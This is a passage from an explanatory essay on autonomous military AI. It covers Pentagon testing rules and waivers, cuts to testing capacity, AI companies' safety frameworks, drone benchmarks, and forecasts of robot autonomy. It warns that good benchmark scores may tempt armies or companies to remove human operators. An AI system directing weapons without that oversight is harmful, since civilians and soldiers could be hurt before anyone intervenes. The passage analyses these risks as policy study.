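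Later changes to a weapon's software also require appropriate testing. This could matter a lot for a commander model, because AI companies replace their models every few months, and hundreds of successes with the old version are only partial evidence about the new one. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules, which are in a separate section.

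These rules may change in the update that the White House ordered in June 2026. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that he was concerned about a revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians.

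The Pentagon also cut its testing office's staff by almost 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent in May 2025, according to Steckler. Two former directors of testing warned that soldiers could end up with new tools that fail when they are most needed. Steckler gives the example of Switchblade drones, which the Replicator programme fielded quickly after limited testing and which then performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine.

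Testing takes time. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019, and accidents grounded the fleet a year later. Ukraine has cut testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works for a cheap drone with a human pilot, as Steckler accepts, but it would be a poor rule for a force that could attack civilians before anyone stopped using it.

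GovAI wants the Pentagon to develop evaluations of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making under harsh, realistic conditions. It is partly unsettled who would run them. The National Law Review reports that under the plan for the Autonomous Warfare Command, one joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. These arrangements could speed up testing, but an organisation that wants to deploy a system has a reason to judge it leniently.

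### Do AI safety frameworks cover robots?

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's covered similar dangers, along with harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's covered automated AI research and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these 2025 versions had a separate threshold for controlling robots, but the companies revise them often.

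The government-backed UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and is best known for its work on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and software agents. As a research organisation, it doesn't decide which models companies may release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews scientific evidence for governments but doesn't set pass marks.

Companies can still test robot skills without a formal threshold, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic uses its drone results to explain why it needs new classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to misuse Claude for surveillance and conventional weapons development. These classifiers only limit use of Anthropic's own service. They don't affect open-weight models, which did worse than the best Claude models in these tests but completed some of the tasks.

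A benchmark can also become an informal threshold for removing human oversight. Anthropic expects that once models reliably pass a baseline like the one in Drone-Bench, people will be under pressure to treat oversight as a burden. It notes that people approved almost every action by early coding agents but within months let them work with little supervision. If the same happens with robots, a company or army might remove the operator because of a good score on five office tasks, which would be reading far too much into the evidence.

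### Forecasts for robots

Forecasts of AI progress often rely on software tasks, and few are about robots. One exception is GovAI's estimate of one to three years, but it covers what a drone could carry, not when a drone could fight without a pilot.

Steckler expects the difficulty to vary with the machine's size. He thinks large, expensive aircraft, such as the uncrewed jets that accompany fighters, will probably have enough computing power and sensors for capable autonomy very soon. Small, cheap drones still need major improvements in models, chips and batteries. He therefore suggests that over the next two or three years the US could get many cheap drones with human operators and far fewer large autonomous ones.

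Average performance on Drone-Bench trails the best single run by about six months. If this gap holds, a rough forecast is that models will do all five tasks consistently about six months after one first succeeds at map-building. But the tests used slow drones and a few people in one office, so even consistent success would fall far short of a military task such as holding a bridge.

Improvements in AI models' software skills should carry over fairly directly to robotics tasks that are mostly programming, and Claude's progress in Project Fetch and Drone-Bench is consistent with this. These improvements may carry over much less to skills that depend on physical data or small onboard models. METR compared several fields in 2025 and found that Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly than models' software engineering.

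Progress with physical systems can also stall or reverse. Steckler describes how developers trained self-driving cars on crash data, which made the cars swerve so hard to avoid accidents that they had more of them. He also cites studies suggesting that the kind of detection model usually carried by drones has stopped improving much on leading benchmarks. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting, although autonomous features have become easier to get. If an army like Ukraine's began training far fewer pilots while flying as many drones, that would be better evidence of autonomy than most demonstrations.

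### Results that would be stronger evidence

Some future results would say much more about each ability than the existing tests do:

| Ability | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|
| Moving each machine | One VLA clears wreckage at ten unfamiliar outdoor sites with two kinds of tracked machine, without new demonstrations |
| Turning an order into actions | A model completes 59 out of 59 unfamiliar missions with real drones from one-sentence orders, with every collision counted as a failure |
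| Dividing the work | A commander model directs 100 real robots of several kinds while testers disable some of them, and does better than a conventional optimiser |
| Planning over days | A physical force watches and supplies a site for 48 hours, and the testers publish every human intervention |
| Planning against an opponent | A model repeatedly beats experienced officers who have studied its earlier games |
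| Working through jamming | A force completes its missions while a separate team chooses when and how to jam it |

A full exercise combining all six abilities would be even more convincing, because it would also test whether they work together. Such an exercise would be too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, but 14 successes in 14 independent exercises would show a reliability of at least about 80 per cent under the conditions tested, provided that someone other than the developer chose those conditions and the opponents.
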